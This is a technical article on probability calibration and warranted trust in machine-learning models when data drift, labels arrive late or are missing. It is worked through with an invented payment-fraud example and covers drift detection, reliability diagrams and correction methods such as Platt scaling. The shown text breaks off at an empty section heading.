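# Calibration and Trust in Machine Learning When the Training Data Change

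## Calibration, trust and stable data: the basic ideas

Many machine-learning models output a probability, such as a 60% chance of rain tomorrow or a 12% chance that a tumour is malignant, and leave the decision to someone else. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and the observed frequencies. For example, it rains on about 60% of the days to which a calibrated weather model gives a 60% chance of rain. A single day can't confirm or refute that figure, so checking it requires many cases with known outcomes. The result applies to new cases only if they resemble the ones checked. Most difficulties arise because new cases often differ from the old ones, as when hospitals admit different patients or criminals change their methods after a model is trained.

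Most of the worked numbers from here on come from an invented example. A payment company runs a model that gives each payment a score between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability that the payment is fraudulent. Of the scored payments, 10% are fraudulent. This is far above the rate in ordinary card traffic because the company scores only payments that simpler rules have already flagged. The label of a case is its true outcome, once known. Labels arrive after two months, when cardholders have read their statements and disputed what they did not buy. Each month the company gets labels for 500 payments that had scores near 0.30 and that it let through. If the model is calibrated, about 150 of these are fraudulent.

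### Calibration and discrimination

Write p(x) for the model's output on a case x, and y for the label: 1 for fraud, 0 for an honest payment. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, define a perfectly calibrated model as one for which

$$E[\,y \mid p(x) = v\,] = v$$

for every value v that the model outputs. In words, the average label among cases scored v is v.

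Discrimination is a different property, which describes how well the scores rank fraudulent payments above honest ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen honest payment, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

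The Brier score mixes the two properties. It is the mean squared difference between probability and label over n cases, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) looks at calibration alone. Its exact form is the average of |E[y | p(x)] − p(x)| over all cases. In practice an analyst sorts the cases into bins of similar score and computes

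$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b \rvert$$

where bin b holds n_b cases with average label ȳ_b and average score p̄_b.

Three models score the same 1,000 payments, 100 of which are fraudulent. Model A gives every payment a score of 0.10. Model B gives 0.05 to 800 payments, of which 40 are fraudulent, and 0.30 to the other 200, of which 60 are fraudulent. Model C doubles B's scores, so it ranks the payments in the same order.

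| Model | Scores | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 for all | 0.50 | 0 | 0.090 |
| B | 0.05 or 0.30 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.080 |
| C | 0.10 or 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.100 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated but useless to an investigator, because it gives no reason to open one file before another. Model C ranks payments as well as B does, but only 30% of the payments it scores at 0.60 are fraud, and its Brier score is worse than A's. In a standard decomposition, the Brier score equals the squared calibration gap, minus the spread of the groups' fraud rates around the overall rate, plus a term that depends only on how common fraud is. This gives 0 − 0.010 + 0.090 = 0.080 for B and 0.020 − 0.010 + 0.090 = 0.100 for C.

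Halving C's scores turns it into B. This is recalibration, which adjusts a model's output probabilities without changing the model itself. Recalibrating A in this way cannot improve its ranking, because a strictly increasing rescaling keeps every pair of scores in the same order and so leaves the AUC unchanged. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on correcting estimates that rest on proxy measurements, contains a short proof. Improving the ranking requires new inputs, a different model or retraining (fitting the model again on newer data).

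Some real models also rank cases well but are poorly calibrated. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) evaluated ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. The model had a high AUC of 0.91, but the women had 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. They point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged but would steer women at extreme risk away from the surgery they need.

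ECE can miss errors that cancel out within a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. Suppose half the payments in a bin score 0.25 and 35% of them are fraud, while the other half score 0.35 and 25% are fraud. The average score and the fraud rate are both 0.30, so the bin contributes nothing to the ECE. ECE can also change sharply when the model barely changes. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two equally common inputs, one always labelled 0 and the other always 1. A model that outputs 0.5 for both has an ECE of zero. If it instead outputs 0.499 for the first and 0.501 for the second, the exact ECE rises to 0.499, although the model has, if anything, improved. An ECE figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how the outputs were binned.

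Some systems output a set of possible answers instead of a probability. Coverage is then the share of cases in which the set C(x) contains the true value:

$$\text{coverage} = P\big(y \in C(x)\big)$$

Conformal prediction uses any model's past errors to build prediction sets meant to contain the true answer at a rate chosen in advance, say 90%. This rate is called coverage. Like calibration, coverage can be achieved trivially. If 10% of payments are fraudulent, a system that outputs the set {honest} for every payment reaches 90% coverage but detects no fraud.

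### What "stable data" means

Calibration is useful when someone acts on the score. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 0.9, so the best rule is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. They prove that someone who has only a calibrated forecast can do no better than apply this rule to it, even if a far better forecaster exists. Calibrated models have this property for every decision and every set of losses, and no other models do. But the proof averages over one fixed distribution of cases, so a model calibrated on last year's payments has the guarantee only for payments like last year's. It also averages over everyone, so a model can be calibrated overall and still give misleading scores for a small group of patients with an unusual medical history.

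Two terms make "payments like last year's" precise. Data are stationary when the probability distribution of the process that produces them does not change over time. They are exchangeable when their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering of the cases, as with cards from a well-shuffled deck. Exchangeability is the stricter condition. If thieves test stolen cards in bursts that come equally often in every month, the payments are stationary but not exchangeable, because shuffling them would break up the bursts.

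Stability can fail in three basic ways:

- Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs while the relation of label to input stays the same, as when foreign payments double during the holidays but each kind of payment is as risky as before.
- Label shift is a change in how common each label is while the inputs typical of each label stay the same, as when a gang doubles the number of frauds using its old methods.
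- Concept drift is a change in the relation of label to input, as when thieves switch to small grocery purchases that used to be harmless.

Real changes usually mix these kinds, but the distinction matters because each kind distorts the probabilities differently, and the AUC may not reveal the distortion. Discrimination depends only on how scores are distributed among positive cases and among negative ones. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) observes that changing only the ratio of positive to negative cases therefore does not change the AUC. A team that monitored only the AUC could miss a doubling in the fraud rate.

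### Labels: how many, how late, and for whom

Whether anyone can notice such changes depends partly on how many labels there are and how soon they arrive. The number of labels limits how small a calibration gap an analyst can distinguish from chance. The fraud team has 500 labels a month in the band near 0.30, however many million payments it scores. Label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of its label. In the fraud example, a check run at the end of May uses payments from March and earlier, so it cannot detect a new kind of fraud that began in April.

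The third problem is selective labels, which exist only for some cases because the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. When the company blocks a payment, the charge never appears on a statement for the cardholder to dispute, so nobody learns whether it was fraudulent. Waiting longer does not produce the missing labels, and neither does more traffic, since a company with ten times the traffic also has ten times as many blocked payments without labels.

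### When trust is warranted

Trust in a system is warranted when people rely on it no more than the evidence of its reliability supports. The trust people feel can go well beyond that evidence. Waters and Gobet, in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, describe experiments by Krügel and colleagues (2022) in which participants took an algorithm's advice on ethical dilemmas even after learning that it imitated convicted criminals.

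Calibrating a model also does not automatically give its users the right amount of confidence. In an experiment reported in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells were cancerous, practising alongside a neural network that was right 94% of the time. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy, another saw recalibrated probabilities, and the rest saw only its verdicts. When the participants later worked alone, only the group that had seen the original probabilities had become better calibrated, with the calibration part of their Brier score falling from about 0.06 to 0.04. The experiment measured unaided judgement, not reliance on the network, so it is indirect evidence about trust.

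Psychologists have studied when to trust human experts, and much of their answer also applies to machine learning. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals who made good snap judgements, while Daniel Kahneman had documented bad ones. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues to what will happen, and the person must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Nurses who sense an infection in a newborn before the blood test comes back meet both conditions. Stock-pickers and long-range political forecasters don't, because their environments are not regular enough. Kahneman and Klein also conclude that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is right, because it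 often reflects how well the evidence fits together and says little about the quality of that evidence.

Regularity and good feedback don't always occur together. Waters and Gobet give the example of roulette, where feedback is instant and accurate but there is nothing to learn. The psychologist Robin Hogarth focused on feedback. He called a learning environment kind when feedback is accurate and plentiful, and wicked when it is poor, misleading or missing. His best-known example is a physician in early twentieth-century New York who diagnosed typhoid by feeling patients' tongues, and whose forecasts kept coming true because his hands were spreading the disease.

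A later version of the idea fits machine learning better. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting in which someone learns with the setting in which they apply the lesson, and calls the environment kind if the two match and wicked otherwise. Its running example is a manager who selects job applicants by a test. The manager never sees how low scorers would have performed, because the firm did not hire them. Blocked payments leave the same gap in the fraud data. Then the local university lowers its admission standards and strong candidates stop applying, so the mix of inputs changes without the manager noticing. Change alone does not make an environment wicked, however, since someone who has lived through several years can learn the pattern of the seasons.

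The comparison with a learning algorithm holds well for the need for feedback. Kahneman and Klein list conditions for replacing judgement with an algorithm, including a reliable and measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and a low likelihood that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. These conditions nearly amount to requiring labels and stable data.

Algorithms need less regularity than people do because they can exploit cues too faint for people to use consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies in which statistical prediction beat clinicians in 63, roughly tied in 65 and lost in 8. Calibration does not require predictable outcomes, but it does require stable frequencies. A model that assigns 1/37 to every pocket of a fair 37-pocket roulette wheel is perfectly calibrated as long as the wheel stays fair.

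A company can store every probability its model outputs and compare them with the labels. If they match, the model's stated confidence deserves some reliance in a way that an expert's feeling of certainty does not. But Kahneman and Klein count the ability to recognise an unfamiliar situation as a mark of real expertise, and an ordinary fraud model lacks this ability unless someone builds it in. It will give 0.30 to a type of payment that never occurred in its training data, and that output looks the same as a 0.30 for a familiar type.

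A system's autonomy is the range of decisions it carries out without a person reviewing them first. A fraud model that blocks only payments scoring above 0.95 and sends the other doubtful ones to staff has less autonomy than one that decides every case. Kahneman and Klein hold that people must supervise algorithms that replace human judgement, and must continuously monitor both the algorithms' performance and changes in the environment. They also note that people grow more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, which is known as automation bias. A member of staff who approves every block the model proposes does not reduce its autonomy in practice.

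## Measuring how stable the data are and how soon labels arrive

Before a team can test calibration, it needs to know which past cases still resemble current ones and which of those cases have labels. It can find out both in five steps, using records that most companies already keep: the inputs, score, decision and label of each case, with their dates.

### Step 1: put the data in time order

The team sorts the cases by the date of the prediction and groups them into equal periods, such as months. A fraud from March that the cardholder disputed in May belongs to March. Shuffling the data before splitting them into training and test sets, as analysts routinely do, spreads every month evenly over both sets and hides any change between months.

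A full year of records helps to separate a trend from seasonal variation. In their paper on the software library *dashi*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.57 million emergency calls from the Valencia region and found that the language of the dispatchers' notes cycled between warm and cold months. A fraud team should therefore compare December with the previous December as well as with November.

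### Step 2: compare the inputs and scores of different periods

*Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) describes two main ways to compare periods without labels. Analysts compare either the inputs or the model's predictions.

For a single numerical input, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the widest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_z \lvert F_{\text{old}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z) \rvert$$

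Here F(z) is the share of cases with a value of at most z. If 60% of January's payments were €50 or less but only 45% of June's were, and the gap is no wider at any other amount, the distance is 0.15.

The Jensen–Shannon distance also works for categories. With P and Q as the two distributions, M as their average and D_KL as the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average log-ratio of two probabilities), it is

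$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)}$$

The Jensen-Shannon distance, calculated with base-2 logarithms, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If foreign payments rise from 10% to 20% of all payments, the distance is 0.12. Fernández-Narro and colleagues compute it for every pair of periods, which also shows whether a change was sudden or gradual.

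Analysts often add a significance test, but its result depends heavily on the number of cases. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance must reach about 0.086 to be significant at the 5% level with 500 cases in each period, but only 0.002 with a million in each. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, cites a study of supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues in which every such test was highly significant and none of the differences mattered in practice. Comparing the distance itself with the distances between ordinary past months is more useful. A team that tests each of 50 inputs should also tighten the threshold, for instance with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by 50.

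Testing inputs one at a time misses changes in how they combine. Foreign payments and night-time payments may each be as common as before but now coincide. A classifier trained to separate old cases from new ones can detect this. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, set it up as follows:

1. Mark each old case 0 and each new case 1, and split both groups in half.
2. Train a classifier on one half of each group.
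3. Measure its accuracy on the other halves. If the groups are the same size and nothing has changed, accuracy should be near 50%, and a binomial test gives the odds of a larger value by chance.
4. If accuracy is clearly higher, look at the cases that the classifier most confidently marks as new.

The team must leave out dates and serial numbers, which would separate the periods perfectly without revealing anything about the payments.

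Rabanser and colleagues tested the method on two collections of images that they had altered in different ways. The classifier detected 21% of the changes from 100 new images, 51% from 1,000 and 67% from 10,000. With the same numbers of images, a simpler check detected 47%, 70% and 79%. It compared the distributions of the probabilities that an existing image-recognition model gave to old and new images. A fraud team can run the same check on the scores it already stores, although detection rates for altered images may not carry over to payments.

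### Why a large distance can be harmless and a small one serious

These distances describe inputs and scores, but calibration is about how scores relate to labels. Suppose foreign payments double but the model's score for each kind of payment still matches its fraud rate. The distance between the old and new inputs is 0.12, yet the model is still calibrated.

Rabanser and colleagues found real changes of this harmless sort. In one test, the old images showed objects from one side and the new images showed the same objects from the other. Their method flagged the change, but the image classifier was as accurate as before. They also found that the sixes in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, are slightly tilted in the training part and straighter in the test part. This difference was highly statistically significant (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰) but harmless.

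Now suppose the company scores 100,000 payments a month. Of these, 5,000 are small grocery purchases that the model scores at 0.02, and 100 of those are fraudulent. Thieves then add 1,000 fraudulent grocery purchases. Groceries rise from 5% to 5.9% of payments, a Jensen–Shannon distance of only 0.02, which is about a seventh of the distance for the harmless shift. But 1,100 of the 6,000 grocery purchases, or 18%, are now fraudulent, while the model still gives each a 2% chance of fraud.

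In the extreme case, the relation between inputs and labels changes while the inputs stay the same. Solozobov simulated this with 1.37 million loans made by Lending Club over 11 years. His four label-free monitors, which tracked the inputs, the scores and two measures of the model's certainty, did not change at all. This was inevitable because the same inputs produce the same scores, and he presents the result as a check on a structural limit. All four monitors can therefore stay unchanged when calibration is completely lost. When he altered the inputs as well, the population stability index, a measure of distance common in banking, rose by up to 1.84, compared with a customary alarm level of 0.2.

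*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) also states that, until labels arrive, concept drift can be detected only if the inputs also change. Input distances are still worth computing because they are available early and indicate where to look. Where people can label cases on demand, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling only those that look most typical of the new period and checking the model on them. In their experiments, this required 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling every case. Fraud teams can't always do this, because often only the cardholder knows whether a payment was genuine.

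### Step 3: compare label rates within score bands

Labels give direct evidence of how stable the data are. The team plots the fraud rate by month of prediction for each band of scores, because a rise in one band can cancel a fall in another in the overall rate.

In the band near 0.30, 500 labels give a monthly fraud rate with a standard error of √(0.21/500), or 2.0 percentage points. A stable, calibrated band will usually produce between 130 and 170 frauds a month. If the true rate climbs by one point a month, the expected count goes from 150 to 155 to 160, and no single month looks unusual. A straight line fitted to six months of data estimates the slope with a standard error of about 0.5 points a month, so a drift of one point a month is barely detectable. With twelve months of data, the standard error falls to about 0.17.

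The fraud rate can also change because cases are labeled differently, which the team can check by comparing the inputs of cases with the same label over time. Fernández-Narro and colleagues simulated 96,000 patient records in which hospital staff miscoded diagnoses of gestational diabetes for two years. In those years, many patients recorded as diabetic had low fasting glucose, while patients recorded as healthy looked the same throughout. That pattern suggests a change in how staff recorded diagnoses rather than in the disease.

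### Step 4: chart the label delay

The team picks a past month for which all labels have arrived and plots the share that had arrived after one week, two weeks and so on. Solozobov gives typical delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) reports that labels for malicious software can take from ten days to more than two years to settle.

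The two labels usually arrive at different speeds. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) notes that most frauds come to light quickly, while a payment counts as honest only after a fixed period without a dispute. In *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2018) describe a Microsoft database that marked every new payment "not fraud" and changed the entry only after a chargeback, when the bank returned the money to the cardholder. The latest months in such a database always show less fraud than actually occurred.

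Suppose cardholders dispute 40% of frauds within one month and the rest within two. After one month, only 60 of the eventual 150 frauds among the 500 payments scored near 0.30 have been reported. The apparent rate is 12%, so a perfectly calibrated model seems to overstate the risk by 18 points. Dividing 60 by 0.40 recovers the 150, but the standard error of the rate rises from 2.0 to about 3.6 points. The correction also fails if the delay changes, for example because cardholders read their statements late during the holidays. Li and colleagues warn against the simpler alternatives, because estimates from fully settled months alone are outdated and treating unsettled labels as final is misleading.

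Each source of labels needs its own curve. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) lists three kinds of fraud feedback that differ in delay and reliability. The system in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) combines one model trained on investigators' recent verdicts with another trained on transactions old enough to count as settled. Investigators' verdicts come sooner but cover only the transactions that triggered an alert.

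A test that ignores the delay in labels can lead to choosing the wrong method. *Machine Learning (In) Security* describes a simulation with Android apps and a model that learned continuously. When labels arrived immediately, adding a drift detector (an alarm that triggers an update) greatly improved malware detection. When labels arrived late, adding it made detection worse, because the data used for the update were already out of date.

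### Step 5: list the cases whose labels never arrive

The final step is to count the cases that will never get a label, grouped by score and by the decision that prevented the label. Doctors have long known this problem of selective labels as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to Begg and Greenes (1983), who studied diagnostic tests whose accuracy was known only for patients selected for a definitive examination.

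Missing labels can distort the measured fraud rate even in a band that has plenty of labels. The 500 payments near 0.30 represent their band only if nobody removed the suspicious ones first. Suppose 600 payments score near 0.30 and 180 are fraudulent, which matches the model's prediction. Staff block 100 of the 600, including 80 frauds. The 500 payments that go through contain 100 frauds, a rate of 20%. The model then appears to overstate the risk by 10 percentage points because most of the payments that staff blocked were fraudulent.

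In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the problem while advising a company that made small loans. Where a proposed model was stricter than the loan officers, repayment records showed whether the model or the officers had been right, but where it was more lenient, no loan had been made, so there was no record. Without further assumptions, the data give only a range for the model's performance, and the range widens with the share of cases that the live system refused and the new model would accept. Suppose the payment company lets through 90,000 payments, 4,000 of them fraudulent, and a new model would let through the same payments plus 2,000 that the company now blocks. The new total could be from 4,000 to 6,000 frauds.

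Lenders sometimes extrapolate, estimating the missing outcomes with a model fitted to accepted applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that the labelled cases alone do not determine the average loss over everyone, so some assumption about the unlabelled cases is unavoidable. Extrapolation assumes that refused cases behave like accepted ones with the same recorded inputs. This assumption fails if staff act on something they didn't record. The company also can't check it for scores above 0.95 if it blocks every such payment. Letting a small random share of those payments through would provide some labels, but it would also allow some fraud.

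Retraining only on accepted cases can produce a model arbitrarily far from the one that full labels would give. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows this with an example where every model the company might deploy accepts only one type of case, so the company never gets labels for the others.

Another response is to use a proxy label, a measurable outcome that stands in for the one of interest. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients whose treatment made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered, so experts had to guess. It evaluates the model separately on these patients and on patients with known outcomes, which keeps the guesses from being mistaken for observations.

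Fraud labels are proxies, because a chargeback records a successful dispute, not a theft. If cardholders overlook one fraud in ten, the observed rate in a band with a true rate of 30% will settle at 27%, and more data will not correct the error. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, gives the example of health-care cost used as a proxy for health-care need. It recommends documenting who chose each label, how they produced it and where a proxy might introduce bias.

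### How often models degrade with age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tried to measure how common degradation is. They paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets covering the weather in Basel, delays at hospitals and airports, and share prices. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data ending at a random date, then compared its mean squared error at that date with its error later. They chose data without gaps or abrupt changes and used only models that predicted well at first. Even so, performance degraded in 91% of the 128 pairs.

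If the cases had been exchangeable, a model's expected error would not have depended on its age. The result therefore indicates that series that look steady on a plot often aren't steady enough for a model trained on them to stay accurate. The choice of model also mattered. On one dataset, a neural network deteriorated after a good first year, while a linear model stayed accurate for several years.

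Vela and colleagues measured the size of models' errors, not their calibration, and all the models predicted quantities such as temperatures and waiting times. The 91% is therefore not the probability that a given fraud model has lost its calibration. It also counts slow decline and sudden collapse together. Many of the datasets are similar, since 26 of the 32 come from American airports or the S&P 500, and none of the models was in real use.

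Newer evidence from the Valencian emergency calls, which run from 2014 to 2025, is less uniform. Fernández-Narro and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise life-threatening emergencies from the dispatchers' notes. Classifiers trained only on the earliest calls, from before a change in protocols and record-keeping, did worst on other years, while those trained on all the accumulated data performed steadily on recent calls. Every classifier did unusually well on 2020, probably because lockdown had removed many routine emergencies and made the remaining calls easier to classify. Performance seems to have depended more on what happened between training and use than on how much time passed. The study measured AUC, so it too doesn't show whether the classifiers stayed calibrated.

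### How far back to look

Vela and colleagues call it a serious challenge to find training data that are both recent and plentiful enough. Anyone estimating a current fraud rate faces the same trade-off between recency and quantity, which a short calculation illustrates.

The team averages the labels from the most recent m months that have any. It gets n labels a month, each with variance v, so chance contributes v/(nm) to the squared error. The labels are d + m/2 months old on average, where d is the delay. If the true rate moves by b a month, the average is out of date by b(d + m/2). The expected squared error is

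$$\text{error}^2 = \frac{v}{nm} + b^2\left(d + \frac{m}{2}\right)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window:

$$m^2\left(d + \frac{m}{2}\right) = \frac{v}{n b^2}$$

For the band near 0.30, v = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and n = 500. If the fraud rate drifts by one percentage point a month, b = 0.01. With no delay, the best window is about 2.0 months and the typical error (the square root of the formula) is 1.8 percentage points. With the two-month delay, the best window is about 1.3 months and the typical error is 3.2 points. The table gives the typical error for other windows.

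| Window | No drift | Drift, no delay | Drift, two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 6 months | 0.8 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 12 months | 0.6 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

A year of labels is the best choice in the first column and the worst in the other two. The delay also keeps the error at or above b × d, here 2 points, however many labels there are. Getting eight times as many labels would reduce the error from 3.2 to 2.5 points, while getting the same 500 labels one month sooner would reduce it to 2.4.

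The formula assumes steady linear drift and independent cases. After a sudden jump, the best window starts at the jump. If one gang makes dozens of payments, the labels on those payments largely repeat one another. If 500 labels carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the best window grows to 3.5 months and the error to 3.0 points, even when labels arrive without delay.

In practice nobody knows b in advance, so Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, choose the window from the data. They compare the average over each window with the averages over all shorter ones and treat any difference too large for chance as evidence that the longer window contains outdated cases. They then pick the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and noise. They prove that the result is as good as if they had known the pattern of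 change, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. When drift is bounded, they find the same scaling as the formula above, so drift eight times as fast shrinks the best window to a quarter of its length and doubles the error. But their method assumes labels from the current period, so it cannot remove the floor on the error that a delay creates.

The same trade-off appears when a model relearns after a change. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) compared training windows of 100 to 2,000 cases. After the data changed, the model with the largest window adapted more slowly than the one with the smallest but eventually performed better.

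### Four data situations

To classify its data, a team first decides how large an error it can tolerate. For a standard error of one percentage point, the fraud band needs 0.21/0.01² = 2,100 labels, or about four months' worth. The data are stable for this purpose if the rate moves by much less than a point in those four months. If the data are changing, labels are prompt when the rate moves by less than a point during the delay before they arrive, and late otherwise.

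| Situation | Example | What limits a calibration check |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, many labels | A factory camera inspecting one product under fixed lighting, with every item tested afterwards | Very little, and there are enough labels to check small groups too |
| Stable, few labels | A clinic for a rare disease with unchanged tests and referrals | Chance, so every label counts and old ones remain useful |
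| Changing, prompt labels | Flight delays, known within hours | The trade-off between recent labels and plentiful ones |
| Changing, late or missing labels | Consumer loans, payment fraud | The delay and the missing cases, which more labels of the usual kind don't fix |

A team with few labels cannot show from the labels alone that its data are stable. With 50 labels a month in a band, its estimate of the drift would still have a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points a month after a year. An estimate of zero would barely rule out a drift of one point a month, so the team also needs to know that the process producing the data has not changed.

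The fraud model is in the fourth situation both because its rate changes by two points while the team waits for labels and because the payments it blocks never get labels.

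## Establishing calibration when the data are stable

The fraud model's data change over time, and its labels come late. Calibration is easier to establish without these problems, so suppose that thieves use the same methods for a year and that the team waits for every label. Payments from different months are then interchangeable, and the team can establish calibration in four steps.

### Step 1: set aside calibration cases and test cases

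The team divides its labelled payments at random into three parts. It trains the model on the largest part, uses the second (the calibration set) to fit a correction to the scores, and leaves the third (the test set) untouched until the end. Splitting at random does no harm here because the data are stable, so there is no change over time that mixing earlier and later payments could obscure.

Training cases can't also be used for calibration, because a model's scores fit the cases it has learned from too well. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain how this happens in image classifiers. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still reduce its loss by raising its confidence, which then exceeds its accuracy on new images. For CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, they used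 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for calibration and 10,000 for testing.

Holding cases back leaves fewer for training. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 kinds of model with and without corrections. The corrected versions had fewer training cases, so a difference in performance could come from the correction or from the smaller training set. A team can avoid this ambiguity by comparing one trained model's scores before and after correction.

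### Step 2: draw a reliability diagram

The team groups the calibration cases into bands of similar score and plots each band's fraud rate against its average score. If the model is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Model C from the earlier example gave a score of 0.10 to a group of payments in which 5% were fraudulent, and 0.60 to a group in which 30% were, so both its points lie below the diagonal. An overconfident model's scores are too extreme, so its points lie above the diagonal at the low end and below it at the high end.

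Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram doesn't show how many cases each band holds. The team should therefore draw a 95% margin around each point, which for a band of n cases with fraud rate p is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Chance alone also puts a perfectly calibrated model off the diagonal, by an average of about 0.8 standard errors. For a band near 0.30, in percentage points:

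| Labels in the band | 95% margin | Average gap if the model is perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0 | 3.7 |
| 500 (one month) | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 2,000 (four months) | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 8,000 (sixteen months) | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many labels. Bands with lower scores need fewer labels for the same margin. At a score of 0.05, about 460 labels give a margin of two points, but that margin is large relative to the score, since the true rate could be anything from 3% to 7%. With ten bands, there is a 40% chance that at least one will fall outside its 95% margin even if the model is perfectly calibrated, so one band outside its margin is weak evidence of a fault.

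### Step 3: fit a correction

Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with two parameters. It first converts each score p to a logit, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), then outputs

$$q = \sigma(az + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The team chooses a and b to minimise the log-loss on the calibration set, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the label that occurred). Changing a spreads the scores out or pulls them together, and changing b shifts them all up or down. For model C, a = 0.81 and b = −1.17 turn 0.10 into 0.05 and 0.60 into 0.30, which fully corrects the model's probabilities.

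Temperature scaling has one parameter, T, and outputs σ(z/T). A value of T above 1 moves scores toward 0.5, and a value below 1 moves them away from it. With more than two classes, it divides every class's logit by T, which never changes the top-ranked class. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, temperature scaling for two classes is Platt scaling with b = 0. It can therefore correct scores that are too extreme or too close to 0.5, but not scores that are too high throughout. No temperature can move model C's 0.60 below 0.5. The best-fitting value, T = 0.82, improves the low scores from 0.10 to 0.065 but moves the high ones from 0.60 to 0.62, further from the true rate of 30%.

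Isotonic regression assumes only that the fraud rate never falls as the score rises. It finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error by merging neighbouring groups whose fraud rates are in the wrong order. If four equally large bands have fraud rates of 8%, 22%, 18% and 41%, it merges the middle two and assigns both 20%. It can correct a curve of any rising shape, but it erases the ranking within each merged step, and with few labels its steps reflect chance variation in the data.

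*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) compares how many labels different corrections need. To reach a calibration error of ε, Platt scaling and similar methods need a number of labels proportional to 1/ε², if a curve of the shape they assume fits the data. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the observed rate in its bin, needs B times as many labels with B bins. Except for isotonic regression, the table's rough figures use the rule of thumb that each free parameter adds about p(1 − p)/n to the mean squared error, with p(1 − p) = 0.21 and a target error of two points. The figure for isotonic regression comes from large-sample theory, for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1.

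| Correction | What it can correct | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Scores too extreme or too timid | About 500 |
| Platt scaling | The same, and scores too high or too low throughout | About 1,000 |
| Histogram binning, 10 bins | Any shape, but only in ten steps | About 5,000 |
| Isotonic regression | Any rising curve | 10,000 or more |

Isotonic regression also gains less from extra labels. Halving its error takes about eight times as many, compared with four times for the others.

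None of these methods can separate cases with the same score. If foreign and domestic payments both score 0.30 but have fraud rates of 40% and 20%, every correction treats them alike. A correction also reproduces any fault in the labels it is fitted to. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) tested nine combinations of model and dataset in which dozens of people had labelled each case and often disagreed. Temperatures fitted to single labels, such as the majority's answer, always left the models more certain than the spread of human answers justified. The loss was small for photographs (0.003 on the Brier score) but larger for judgements about whether one sentence follows from another (0.079).

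### How well calibrated current models are

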